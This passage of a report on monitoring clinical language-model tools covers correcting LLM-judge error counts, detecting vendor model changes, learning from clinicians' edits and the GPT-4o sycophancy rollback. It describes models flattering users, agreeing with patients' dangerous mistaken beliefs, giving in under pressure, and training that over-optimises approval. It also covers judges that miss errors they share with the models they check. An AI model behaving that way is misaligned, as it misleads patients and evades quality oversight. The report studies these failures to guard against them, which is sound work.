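| Other | 9,000 | 200 | 8 | 45 notes | 360 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 36 | | 500 |

Without the weights, the error rate would seem to be 36 out of 400, or 9%. A simple random sample of 400 would need no weights, but it would contain only about 20 errors and about 40 high-risk notes. The weighted sample measures the high-risk error rate to within about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 for the simple random sample, but it measures the overall rate slightly less precisely, to within 2.5 points instead of 2.1.

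The rubric should name specific errors and their severity. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, for example, separate critical omissions, such as a missing warning about a drug the patient must not take, from ordinary incompleteness. The hospital also has to keep the rubric stable, because in the audit of three commercial scribes described earlier, the failure rate depended strongly on the review standard.

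The fifth step is necessary because a few dangerous errors may not show up in a monthly rate. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 notes contain a mistake that could seriously harm someone, such as a tenfold dose. If the judge catches 8 of these and wrongly marks 0.5% of the other notes as severe, clinicians have about 58 notes to check each month, or two a day. That is manageable, but the judge still misses two severe errors, and a random sample of 400 notes would probably miss them too, so staff also need an easy way to report errors themselves.

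### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose 500 of 10,000 notes contain errors, and the judge catches 80% of those (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 5% of the sound notes (a specificity of 95%). It then flags 400 notes with errors and 475 sound ones, or 8.75% of the total. More than half of its flags are false, and the share of notes flagged is 75% higher than the true error rate of 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that statisticians published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

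true error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%

The estimated true error rate depends heavily on how often the judge flags sound notes. The same 8.75% would mean a true error rate of 2.4% if the judge flagged 7% of sound notes, and 7.5% if it flagged 3%.

A correction measured on one model can therefore be wrong for another. Suppose the vendor releases a new version that makes errors in 6% of notes instead of 5%, but the errors are subtler and the judge catches only 60% of them. The judge flags 8.3% of the notes, and the old correction turns this into an error rate of 4.4%, so the hospital would conclude that the new version is safer.

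Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Two models answered questions from a general knowledge test, and other models judged the answers. On the biology questions, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. Fiedler recommends checking the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, separately for each model. A low value makes any corrected estimate unreliable, and if the values differ between the two models, they cannot share a correction.

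### An interval from a small expert sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's estimate of the error rate without estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose clinicians grade another 400 notes, chosen at random, and find errors in 20. The judge flags 35 of the same 400, so it overstates the error rate by 15 notes, or 3.75 percentage points. PPI subtracts this from the 8.75% the judge flagged among the 10,000 notes, which gives a corrected error rate of 5%.

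A refinement called PPI++ starts from the clinicians' error rate and gives the judge only limited weight:

estimate = clinicians' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the 10,000 − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1, the formula is ordinary PPI. In this example, the best value of λ is about 0.43. If the clinicians found 24 errors (6%) and the judge flagged 38 of the 400 notes (9.5%), the sample probably contained more bad notes than usual, and the formula would lower the estimate from 6% to 5.7%.

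*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of each method. Its formulas lead to the following approximate 95% intervals for this example.

| Method | Interval around 5% |
|---|---|
| The clinicians' 400 grades alone | ±2.1 points |
| Judge's count corrected for sensitivity and specificity | ±3.1 points |
| PPI | ±2.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.8 points |

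Two of the three methods that use the judge give less precise estimates than ignoring it. Even with PPI++, the judge's 10,000 grades add only about as much precision as 190 more grades from clinicians would. Having the judge grade more notes would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would narrow the interval only to about ±1.7 points. A better judge, one that caught 90% of errors and wrongly flagged 1% of sound notes, would narrow it to about ±1.2 points.

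So a mediocre judge may not be worth the trouble for a hospital that only wants its overall error rate, but it is more useful for finding individual notes that clinicians should check. All these intervals assume a random sample. If riskier notes are sampled more often, the calculation here needs weights too, to correct for that.

### How well judges agree with clinicians

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026 and compared LLM judges with human experts on three common measures.

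| Measure | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of grades that agree | 13 | 66% to 96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

Judges did best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. One agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 separate statements from hospital summaries, while agreement on mental health counselling was 73%.

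These figures are encouraging, but the percentage of grades that agree, like the percentage of correct answers, can be misleading when errors are rare. The judge in the example above agrees with clinicians on 94.25% of notes, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 95%. Kappa is about 0.55 for the first judge and 0 for the second. A hospital should ask for sensitivity and specificity, which it also needs for the correction.

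A judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on the reference used. In one of the reviewed studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Judges can also fail on unfamiliar material. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa fell from 0.78 when it checked medical concepts to 0.24 when researchers had altered them. Only five of the 134 studies dealt mainly with clinical safety and quality, so there is little evidence about the errors that matter most.

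### Errors that the judge and the model share

Two models that learned from similar data may have the same gaps. Li and colleagues warn that a GPT judge may give high marks to GPT text containing errors that neither model can detect. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore prefer a judge from a different model family. Judges can also rate inaccurate text as accurate because it is fluent.

A judge from a different model family may still miss a model's mistakes. In Fiedler's biology test, a Gemma judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for a Gemma model (sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.18) than for a Qwen model (0.53). A Mistral judge showed the same pattern (0.09 and 0.38), so the gap may reflect harder-to-spot mistakes by the Gemma model rather than a blind spot shared by Gemma models. In mathematics, the Gemma judge did about equally well on both models.

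Several judges can vote, and Li and colleagues found that such groups were among the judges that agreed best with experts. But voting does not remove an error that all the judges make, and models can share errors, as the five image models described earlier did with the product they were checking. The notes that the judge passed contain 100 errors a month, so clinicians also have to grade some of those notes to avoid verification bias.

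### Detecting a change by the vendor

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect that a model has changed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some vendors disclose the highest probabilities. Every hour, the researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities. These vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the software compares averages over many requests. In tests on models the researchers had deliberately altered, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

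The team tracked 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers. None were in OpenAI's 19 services. Thirty-four of the suspected changes were in open-weight models, which anyone can download but these providers were running for customers. Two providers replied to the team's questions but would not give details, though one said it made changes regularly.

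No provider confirmed a change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. Services averaged just under one suspected change per year, so a hospital using a hosted model should expect one. The method also needs the probabilities, which only 23% of the services on one large marketplace supplied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the text of the replies. It looks for prompts where two tokens have almost equal probability, because a tiny change to the model can then change its reply.

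Neither method shows whether the new model is better or worse at medicine, so the hospital re-runs its fixed test cases. Suppose the model fails 10 of 200 cases before an update and 20 after it. If these were two separate samples, the difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.06). But because the cases are the same, the hospital can compare them one by one. If 12 went from pass to fail and 2 from fail to pass, chance is a less likely explanation (p ≈ 0.01). The hospital should run each case several times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and should keep the cases private so that they do not end up in a model's training data.

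In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), models read transcripts of 1,046 calls to patients in a heart trial and recorded whether each patient had died, been in hospital or had surgery. GPT-4's agreement with experts differed between its September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025 versions. A small model that the team had trained for the task agreed with the experts on 93.7% of answers. A hospital that runs such a model on its own systems decides when to change it.

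Hospitals should test a language model through the same interface that its users have. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* describes an OpenAI update that made the 4o model agree with and flatter its users. The fault appeared in the chat product but never in the API, the connection that software developers use, so a hospital that tested 4o through the API would have missed it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update until it passes, but this works only if the vendor lets customers keep the old version in the meantime.

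### Telling a changed model from a changed judge

The judge is usually a vendor's model too. If an update makes it flag 7% of sound notes instead of 5%, the corrected error rate will appear to rise from 5% to 7.5% even though the notes are no worse.

*Who Drifted* separates changes in the judge, the language model that grades outputs, from changes in the monitored system. The current judge regularly regrades a fixed set of old outputs that people have already graded. Because neither the outputs nor the human grades change, any shift in the scores must come from the judge. The method attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs where one Gemini judge replaced another, and in 110 of 120 runs where the judge received stricter instructions. The texts were not medical, and if the judge and the monitored system change together, the method reports only the judge's change.

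With both fixed sets, a hospital can narrow down why the judge is flagging more live notes.

| New answers to the fixed test cases | Judge's scores for old, graded notes | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | Different users, patients or records |
| Worse | As before | A change to the model or its instructions |
| Worse | Harsher | A change to the judge, and perhaps to the model too |

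### Stanford's monitoring of ChatEHR

By the time of Shah and colleagues' report, 1,075 Stanford staff had trained to use ChatEHR and had opened more than 23,000 sessions. The monitoring team sampled 10% of the conversations between 9 September and 1 December 2025. The sample contained 719 summaries of patients' records. Software split each summary into single claims and compared them with the record.

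| | Pilot, July 2025 | General use, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Claims with no basis in the record, per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Claims that contradicted the record, per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

A manual review of the pilot found that most errors involved the order of events, numbers such as test results, who had done what, or the general plan of care. The slight improvement after the pilot may reflect different users and requests. The software can make mistakes too, so its error counts need the same correction as any other judge's. These counts also do not separate trivial errors from dangerous ones.

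At this rate, clinicians received roughly 17,000 unsupported claims in twelve weeks. About 5% of users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive. For summaries of a patient's history, 72.6% of ratings were positive, although half of the sampled summaries contained at least two unsupported claims. Stanford would have learned little about these errors from ratings alone. Clinicians' edits are more informative but also have problems.

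### Monitoring shared capabilities

A hospital that uses language models for dozens of tasks may be unable to review enough outputs from each. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring each capability, such as summarising or translating, across all the tasks that use it.

Their premise is that general models do not degrade in the same way as task-specific ones. A sepsis model learns from a defined group of patients, so they expect it to perform worse as new patients differ more from that group. A general language model was never trained for a particular hospital's task or patients, so they argue against assuming the same decline. Its performance varies for other reasons, such as prompt wording and outdated medical knowledge.

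Both halves of this premise are questionable. Task-specific models do not always decline in every respect. The seven kidney injury models described earlier ranked patients about as well after nine years. Kellogg and colleagues themselves also expect a language model to behave differently across populations in unpredictable ways. If a hospital starts admitting patients with longer histories, the model's summaries may get worse even though the model has not changed. The premise is a reason not to expect a steady decline, but hospitals still have reason to check how new patients affect the model's output.

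The better argument for their proposal, which does not need the premise, is that one fault can affect every task that uses the same model. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Each task has only a few omissions, but together they show that the model leaves out information when the input is too long.

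Pooling outputs across tasks makes some faults easier to detect and others harder. Suppose clinicians review 500 outputs from each of the three tasks, 2% of outputs normally omit something important, and an alarm requires a count more than two standard deviations above normal. The alarm would then require at least 17 omissions in one task, or 41 in all three together.

| Change | Expected count in an affected task | Expected count in all three |
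|---|---|---|
| Omissions rise from 2% to 3% in every task | 15, no alarm | 45, alarm |
| Omissions rise from 2% to 4% in discharge instructions only | 20, alarm | 40, no alarm |

In the experiments in *Who Drifted*, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a slight fall in quality in only one topic, at any tested limit on how many outputs the stronger judge could grade. A monitor that tracked each topic separately did detect it.

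Some omissions also matter more than others. A clinician who reads an incomplete summary can open the full record, but a patient at home with incomplete instructions may not know that anything is missing. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. A sensible compromise is to keep separate charts for risky tasks and add a pooled chart, with slightly higher alarm limits to offset the false alarms that an extra chart brings.

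### Google's multi-method framework

The framework that Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues published in November 2026 combines multiple-choice tests, LLM judges and expert review. Multiple-choice tests are the cheapest to repeat, and expert review is the most realistic. Developers use all three while building the base model, while turning it into a product and after release.

The framework starts from what users are trying to do. For someone checking symptoms, the main danger is that the model fails to point out a warning sign, although too many warnings cause needless anxiety. For a clinician summarising notes, the main danger is an invented or missing fact. The team rejects universal cut-offs, so developers and clinicians then work together to set the passing scores for each use.

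This gives a hospital good questions to ask a vendor, but no measured error rates or example thresholds. The advice on monitoring after release is brief. Developers should track drift and stability, and hospitals should track safety in their own workflows, though the team admits that data held in separate organisations may make this difficult. The team also suggests using several AI checks to clear low-risk outputs automatically and send doubtful ones to clinicians. This would save a lot of work but would let through any error that all the checks miss, so the hospital should have clinicians grade a random sample of the cleared outputs.

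### Long conversations

A reply can be safe on its own and still be part of an unsafe conversation. A chatbot might advise a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, then agree three messages later that the pain is probably indigestion. The reviewer therefore has to grade the whole conversation, including the advice the user ends with.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe tests in which a simulated patient holds back details to see whether the model asks for them. Human testers can also gradually increase the pressure on the model over several messages. In both tests, a hospital can count how often the model fails to send a patient to hospital who needs to go, sounds too sure, or gives in when it should not. It can also count the opposite errors, so that a model can't score well by sending everyone to hospital, never sounding sure or never changing its mind.

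| Failure | Count | Opposite error to count as well |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to escalate | Emergencies that end without advice to seek emergency care | Minor problems sent to emergency care |
| Overconfidence | Wrong answers given with high confidence | Right answers given with low confidence |
| Flattery | Right answers dropped when the user objects without new facts | Wrong answers kept after the user supplies new facts |

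To check for overconfidence, the hospital can also ask the model the same question several times, as the 34-model radiology study did, and count the wrong answers that stay the same.

Short tests can badly underestimate flattery. If a model gives way 3% of the time when a user objects, and each objection has the same effect, it will give way at least once in 26% of conversations with ten objections. Real users may become more insistent and the model may become more or less firm, so the hospital has to measure how often the model gives way in long scripted conversations instead of extrapolating from short ones.

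A random sample will also consist mostly of short exchanges, since about three-quarters of ChatEHR sessions contained a single question. The hospital should therefore deliberately include more long conversations. When a chatbot advises patients, reviewers often cannot find out whether the person really had an emergency. They can count conversations in which the patient mentioned a warning sign and the model did not act on it, but only follow-up with patients would show how many came to harm.

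## What clinicians' edits, ratings and overrides teach a model

Hospital staff correct drafts, click thumbs-up or thumbs-down and dismiss alerts every day. The software records each of these actions as a feedback signal, which a developer could later use to train a model. These signals are very easy to collect, but none of them directly measures whether the model was right.

### Six kinds of signal

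| Signal | Who supplies it | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The clinician who signs the text | The gap between the draft and what that clinician wanted on record | It may add facts the model never had, billing language or personal style |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The few users who choose to click | Satisfaction at that moment | Users may like a wrong answer or dislike a correct one |
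| Override | The clinician who rejects advice or an alert | Disagreement, or inability to act | The clinician may be the one in error |
| Silence | Everyone who changes nothing | That nobody objected | It may mean agreement, haste or lack of interest |
| Patient rating | Patients who respond | Courtesy, clarity and convenience | Patients often cannot see a missed diagnosis |
| Outcome | Records, laboratories and later clinicians | What happened to the patient | It comes late, and care may have changed it |

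The absence of an edit, rating or override is the easiest feedback to misread. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. A developer who treated every unchanged draft as correct would have mislabelled most of the erroneous ones.

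Checking notes still catches many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. But it adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Edits therefore probably show fewer omissions than the notes contain.

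An unused draft may also mean that nobody wanted one. Staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

Overrides can be wrong too. In the Kenyan trial described earlier, clinical officers often did not fully follow red alerts, although experts considered most of the advice sound. If a developer treated all those alerts as false alarms, the next version would learn not to flag patients who needed attention.

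Even a careful correction may not improve care. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians checked notes that the AI system g-AMIE had written after simulated consultations. In 40% of instances, they believed they had a clinically significant reason to edit. An independent panel then compared the edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans. Many edits only shortened the notes, which can be useful in a clinic without improving the diagnosis.

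Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from a small and unrepresentative group of users. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied 74,729 interactions with a language model inside an academic medical centre's record system. Users rated 1,196 of them (1.6%). Residents used the system often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more often.

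Suppose nurses receive 4,000 answers and residents receive another 4,000. Nurses like 80% of their answers and rate 5% of them, while residents like 50% and rate 0.5%. The hospital then has 200 ratings from nurses and 20 from residents. Of these 220 ratings, 77% are positive, although users liked only 65% of the answers.

The rating also depends on who is asking. Unell and colleagues trained a simple model to predict whether the user would reject an answer before it appeared. The model's AUC was about 0.62 when it used only the question, and 0.72 when it also used the user's profession and department and which language model would answer.

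### Edits as a monitoring measure

Edits are more informative than ratings because almost every signed note contains edits. The usual summary is the share of a draft that clinicians keep. *KnowBench* (2026) calls this "Effort Reduction" and proposes it as a common measure for notes, orders and billing codes. It is a sensible measure of saved work, but it also counts an error that the clinician overlooks as work saved.

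Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a version of this measure from a two-month scribe pilot at the University of California, Davis:

share kept = 1 − (words added, replaced or deleted) / (words in the final note)

Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-drafted notes and left 14.9% of notes untouched. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found that clinicians differed by more than their specialties could explain. An AI scribe could therefore look worse because one physician who edits heavily started using it.

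The formula weights every word equally. In a 400-word note, correcting a tenfold dose error may change one word, or 0.25%, while turning 120 words of prose into terse bullet points could easily change 30%. *MindCopilot* (2026) describes the same flaw in measures that count changed characters.

Other text-comparison scores can also miss changes in clinical meaning. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) reports a test with planted defects, such as a sentence moved from the plan into the patient's history. This changed the clinical meaning but kept the same words in the note, so a standard word-overlap score hardly fell. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) proposes measuring edits to patient messages by content and theme instead, which should make important changes easier to see.

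The Davis physicians also rated 356 drafts for safety. They had no concerns about 68%, but judged that 5.3% had errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Physicians edited about 85% of the notes for which the vendor supplied figures. The two samples differ, but many of those edits probably had nothing to do with safety.

In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 clinicians at another Californian health system why they edited the drafts.

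| Reason | Clinicians who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Make the note more professional or quicker to read | 26 |
| Add detail that their specialty needs | 25 |
| Meet billing, legal or evidence standards | 25 |
| Correct inaccuracies | 17 |

One clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, partly for legal protection. Added caution can also correct an error, since some drafts had turned a clinician's "possibly" into a firm diagnosis. But a model that learned from all such edits might hedge about things the clinician was sure of. Edits made for billing could also teach it to write notes that earn more money, which is not the clinical goal.

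Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes. Suppose the unedited share rises from 15% to 30%. Either the drafts have improved or physicians have stopped reading them, and a reviewer could find out which by checking 200 unedited notes for serious errors. There should be very few if physicians were still correcting them. If physicians had stopped reading and the drafts were no better than those at Davis, about 11 of the 200 notes would contain a serious error.

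### The study of clinicians' edits

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to learn from an edit. Developers can train the model to reproduce the edited text, to prefer it to the original draft, or to write drafts that need fewer changes. The first method works poorly if users fix only some of a draft's faults. The second only requires the edit to improve the draft, and the third depends on predicting how much users would edit text they have never seen.

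Misra and colleagues assume that users' edits are reasonably good because users have a stake in the result. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) goes further and treats clinicians' submitted notes as the ground truth, on the grounds that clinicians must review every draft. But even an entirely correct edit can teach the model the wrong thing.

Suppose a clinician edits a discharge summary to add a blood result that the model had no access to. The addition belongs in the patient's record. But if the developer trains the model to produce the edited summary from the same incomplete inputs, the model learns to write plausible blood results without seeing any. Jeong and colleagues studied this problem.

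The estimate that more than 45% of edited scribe notes contain such additions is based on a language model flagging 57% of the 30,000 notes and one of the researchers confirming 80% of the 20 flagged notes they checked, which gives 45.6%. With so few notes checked, the confirmed share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which puts the estimate between 32% and 54%. The true share could be higher, because the estimate leaves out unsupported additions in notes that the model did not flag.

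The team divided each revision into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that each have a single reason, and classified them by three questions.

| Question | Example of yes | Example of no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit change clinical content? | "Antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | Prose becomes bullet points |
| If so, do the model's inputs support it? | The clinician restores a diagnosis that the draft left out | The clinician adds a result the model never saw |
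| Would most clinicians make it? | The clinician corrects which intensive care unit treated the patient | The clinician prefers "y.o." to "year old" |

An edit that passes the second question is a grounded edit. The third separates "global" edits from "personal" ones.

Real edits are private, so the researchers built a partly synthetic dataset from 5,821 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records. Three small open models, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, drafted the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then simulated clinicians' edits by rewriting each draft to match first the content and then the style of the summary a clinician had originally written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and judged them all reasonable.

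GPT-5.5 also classified the edits. It agreed with experts on 75% of cases for the first question, 75% to 80% for the second, and 13 of 25 for the third, which is about as often as a coin toss would. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of those 25.

Before training, the team reversed the edits it wanted to exclude. These are the results for Qwen.

| Training data | Overlap with the clinician's medical terms (0 to 1) | Claims that the patient's notes support | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
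|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.25 | 90% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.38 | 75% | 1.9 |
| Half the unsupported edits reversed | 0.37 | 81% | 2.4 |
| All detected unsupported edits reversed | 0.37 | 88% | 3.3 |

Training on all edits made the summaries more like a clinician's, but much less faithful to the notes. Reversing the unsupported edits recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept almost all of the gain in similarity. Training on raw edits also improved overlap for Gemma and Llama, but lowered accuracy scores from 2.3 to 2.1 for Gemma and from 2.9 to 1.9 for Llama. Training directly on clinicians' own summaries also made all three models less faithful, so the problem arises because clinicians know things the model doesn't.

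The filtered result is less reassuring because Qwen's summaries also grew longer, from an average of 109 words to 280 after training on all edits and 220 after training on filtered ones. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, a summary contained about six times as many unsupported claims after training on all edits, and more than twice as many after training on filtered ones.

Reversing personal edits as well made Qwen and Llama more faithful to the notes, but they captured less of what clinicians had written, perhaps because GPT-5.5 could not reliably recognise personal edits.

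Nurse practitioners then compared the trained models' summaries of ten admissions with the original model's, without knowing which model had written which. They judged only how well the patient's notes supported each summary.

| Training data | Better supported than the original | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Unsupported edits reversed | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Unsupported and personal edits reversed | 5 | 1 | 4 |

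Ten admissions are too few to support a firm conclusion, since chance alone would produce a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven about 11% of the time. The judges also had instructions to ignore usefulness and the severity of errors, so the comparison does not show which summary would be safest for a patient.

GPT-5.5 both simulated the edits and filtered them, which might have made them easier to filter than real clinicians' edits. When Claude Opus 4.8 filtered the edits instead, Qwen's accuracy score was 2.9, well above the 1.9 for raw edits but below the 3.3 in the main experiment. Some edits may also have looked unsupported only because MIMIC-III lacked the relevant notes.

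Five of the six authors list an affiliation with Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, and the sixth acknowledges funding from the company. The scribe data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the 45% estimate. Abridge has no obvious interest in reporting that its users' edits are risky to train on, but it could benefit from a finding that filtering makes them usable. A test on real edits by an independent group would be far more convincing.

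Unsupported edits are still worth keeping, though not in the training data, because they show what information the model lacks. If clinicians repeatedly add blood results, the hospital can connect the scribe to the laboratory system. If they add examination findings, they can say those findings aloud during the visit, as some clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues already do.

### When approval becomes the goal

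Ratings cause a different problem when a developer trains a model heavily on them. At first, ratings rise because the model's answers become clearer and more useful. After the easy improvements have been made, ratings can rise further if the answers please people at the expense of good advice. In this pattern, called over-optimisation of a proxy, the reward keeps rising after the true quality of the answers has peaked and started to fall.

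Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Misra and colleagues give the best trade-off between such a penalty and the cost of users' edits. The same formula works for approval:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(approval / β)

Approval is the chance that the user likes the reply, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets training optimize more strongly for approval.

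Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 patients. Of these, 800 ask an ordinary question, and the original model answers half of them clearly. Patients like 80% of clear answers and 40% of unclear ones. The other 200 patients hold a dangerous mistaken belief, and the original model agrees with 5% of them. These patients like 90% of replies that agree with them and 50% of replies that correct them. A good reply either clearly answers an ordinary question or corrects a dangerous mistaken belief.

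| β | Clear answers | Agrees with a mistaken patient | Replies liked per 1,000 | Good replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 5% | 584 | 590 |
| 0.4 | 73% | 13% | 664 | 760 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 28% | 724 | 849 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 74% | 794 | 837 |
| 0.05 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 819 | 801 |

Approval rises in every row, but the number of good replies peaks at β = 0.2. Stopping there would still be unsafe. If the safety limit allowed the model to agree with at most 10% of mistaken patients, the model would already exceed it at β = 0.4, while approval and the number of good replies were both still rising. A developer who watched only average quality would therefore notice the problem too late.

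### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, is the clearest deployment case. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test for it. It decided to launch based on the users' response.

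The company began the rollout on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the case is consistent with the theory but does not prove it.

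The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of signal as the training. OpenAI's trials compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so users who enjoyed flattery would have raised both the reward in training and the trial's results.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might help if users come to regret bad advice, but a patient who never learns of a missed diagnosis may stay satisfied for years. OpenAI later made a stronger commitment to block a launch over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

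### Flattery in medical advice in 2026

The problem continued after that update. The nine models in the test described in the first section adopted a simulated patient's wrong diagnosis in almost a quarter of conversations.

*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested 19 models against simulated patients in emergency care. Two physicians independently rated 95 of the conversations. One judged that the model gave in to the patient in 45.3% of them, and the other in 44.2%. The simulated patients were designed to pressure the models, so these rates do not show how often models give in during ordinary use. Neither study shows how much of the behaviour comes from training on approval.

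A panel of three LLM judges agreed almost perfectly with the same physicians about which models had given in. But the panel classed 55.8% of conversations as appropriate refusals, while the physicians classed 49.5% and 44.2% that way. It never used the "avoidance" category, which the physicians applied to 5.3% and 10.5% of conversations. A developer who relied on the judges might therefore reward a model for dodging the patient's request instead of explaining why it was unwise.

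### Rules for collecting feedback

Hospitals should collect reports of harm separately from ratings of style. A thumbs-down may mean that a note was too long or that it gave the wrong dose, and the developer can't tell which. The Davis form asked physicians about four types of error and had them rate the severity of each from 0 to 5. Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to complete it, so a separate report need not be a burden. However, most completed fewer than the 20 forms requested.

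A second clinician should review a sample of edits and overrides. The reviewer should see the original and changed versions in random order, with the source notes, and say which is safer without knowing which one a colleague wrote. This can reveal mistaken corrections and those that change only style. The hospital should also include some unedited drafts, because otherwise the reviewer won't see errors in drafts that nobody corrected.

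Ratings should be weighted by the rater's expertise on the point in question, and job title alone is a poor guide to that expertise. A pharmacist's view of a dose deserves more weight than a receptionist's, but the patient is the best judge of whether the instructions were understandable.

A separate weight can correct for groups that rarely respond. In the example of nurses and residents, counting each nurse's rating as 20 answers and each resident's as 200 restores the true figure of 65%. But with only 20 ratings from residents, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the hospital would do better to ask more residents.

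Hospitals have to check dangerous advice against a safety limit, separately from approval ratings, because approval can rise even as dangerous advice becomes more common. Suppose an update gives dangerous advice to 10 more patients in every 1,000, and all 10 switch from thumbs-up to thumbs-down. If the update's friendlier tone wins over 30 other patients, approval still rises by 20 per 1,000.

Finally, developers should keep some kinds of feedback, such as blinded reviewers' severity grades, out of training altogether and use them only for testing. If a model is trained to minimise edits, a low edit rate no longer shows that its drafts are good, since it may have learned to write vague text that nobody bothers to correct. Holding out a random tenth of the ratings doesn't solve this, because the users who gave them are just as likely to favour flattering answers.

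When a report withheld from training reveals a dangerous fault, the developer needs to fix the fault without training on that report. Clinicians can write new training examples of the same fault and keep the original cases for testing. The developer can then check whether the model has learned to avoid the error in cases it was not trained on.

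## Approving updates without losing safety

A new version of a medical AI system can be worse than the one it replaces, even if the developer chose the training feedback well. Whoever approves updates therefore needs to write down an acceptance rule before seeing any results. In the United States, a manufacturer can get such a rule authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

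### The acceptance rule

An update should raise clinical benefit and keep every harm within its safety limit:

lower bound of [B(new) − B(old)] > 0

upper bound of h(k, g) ≤ L(k), for every harm k and every patient group g

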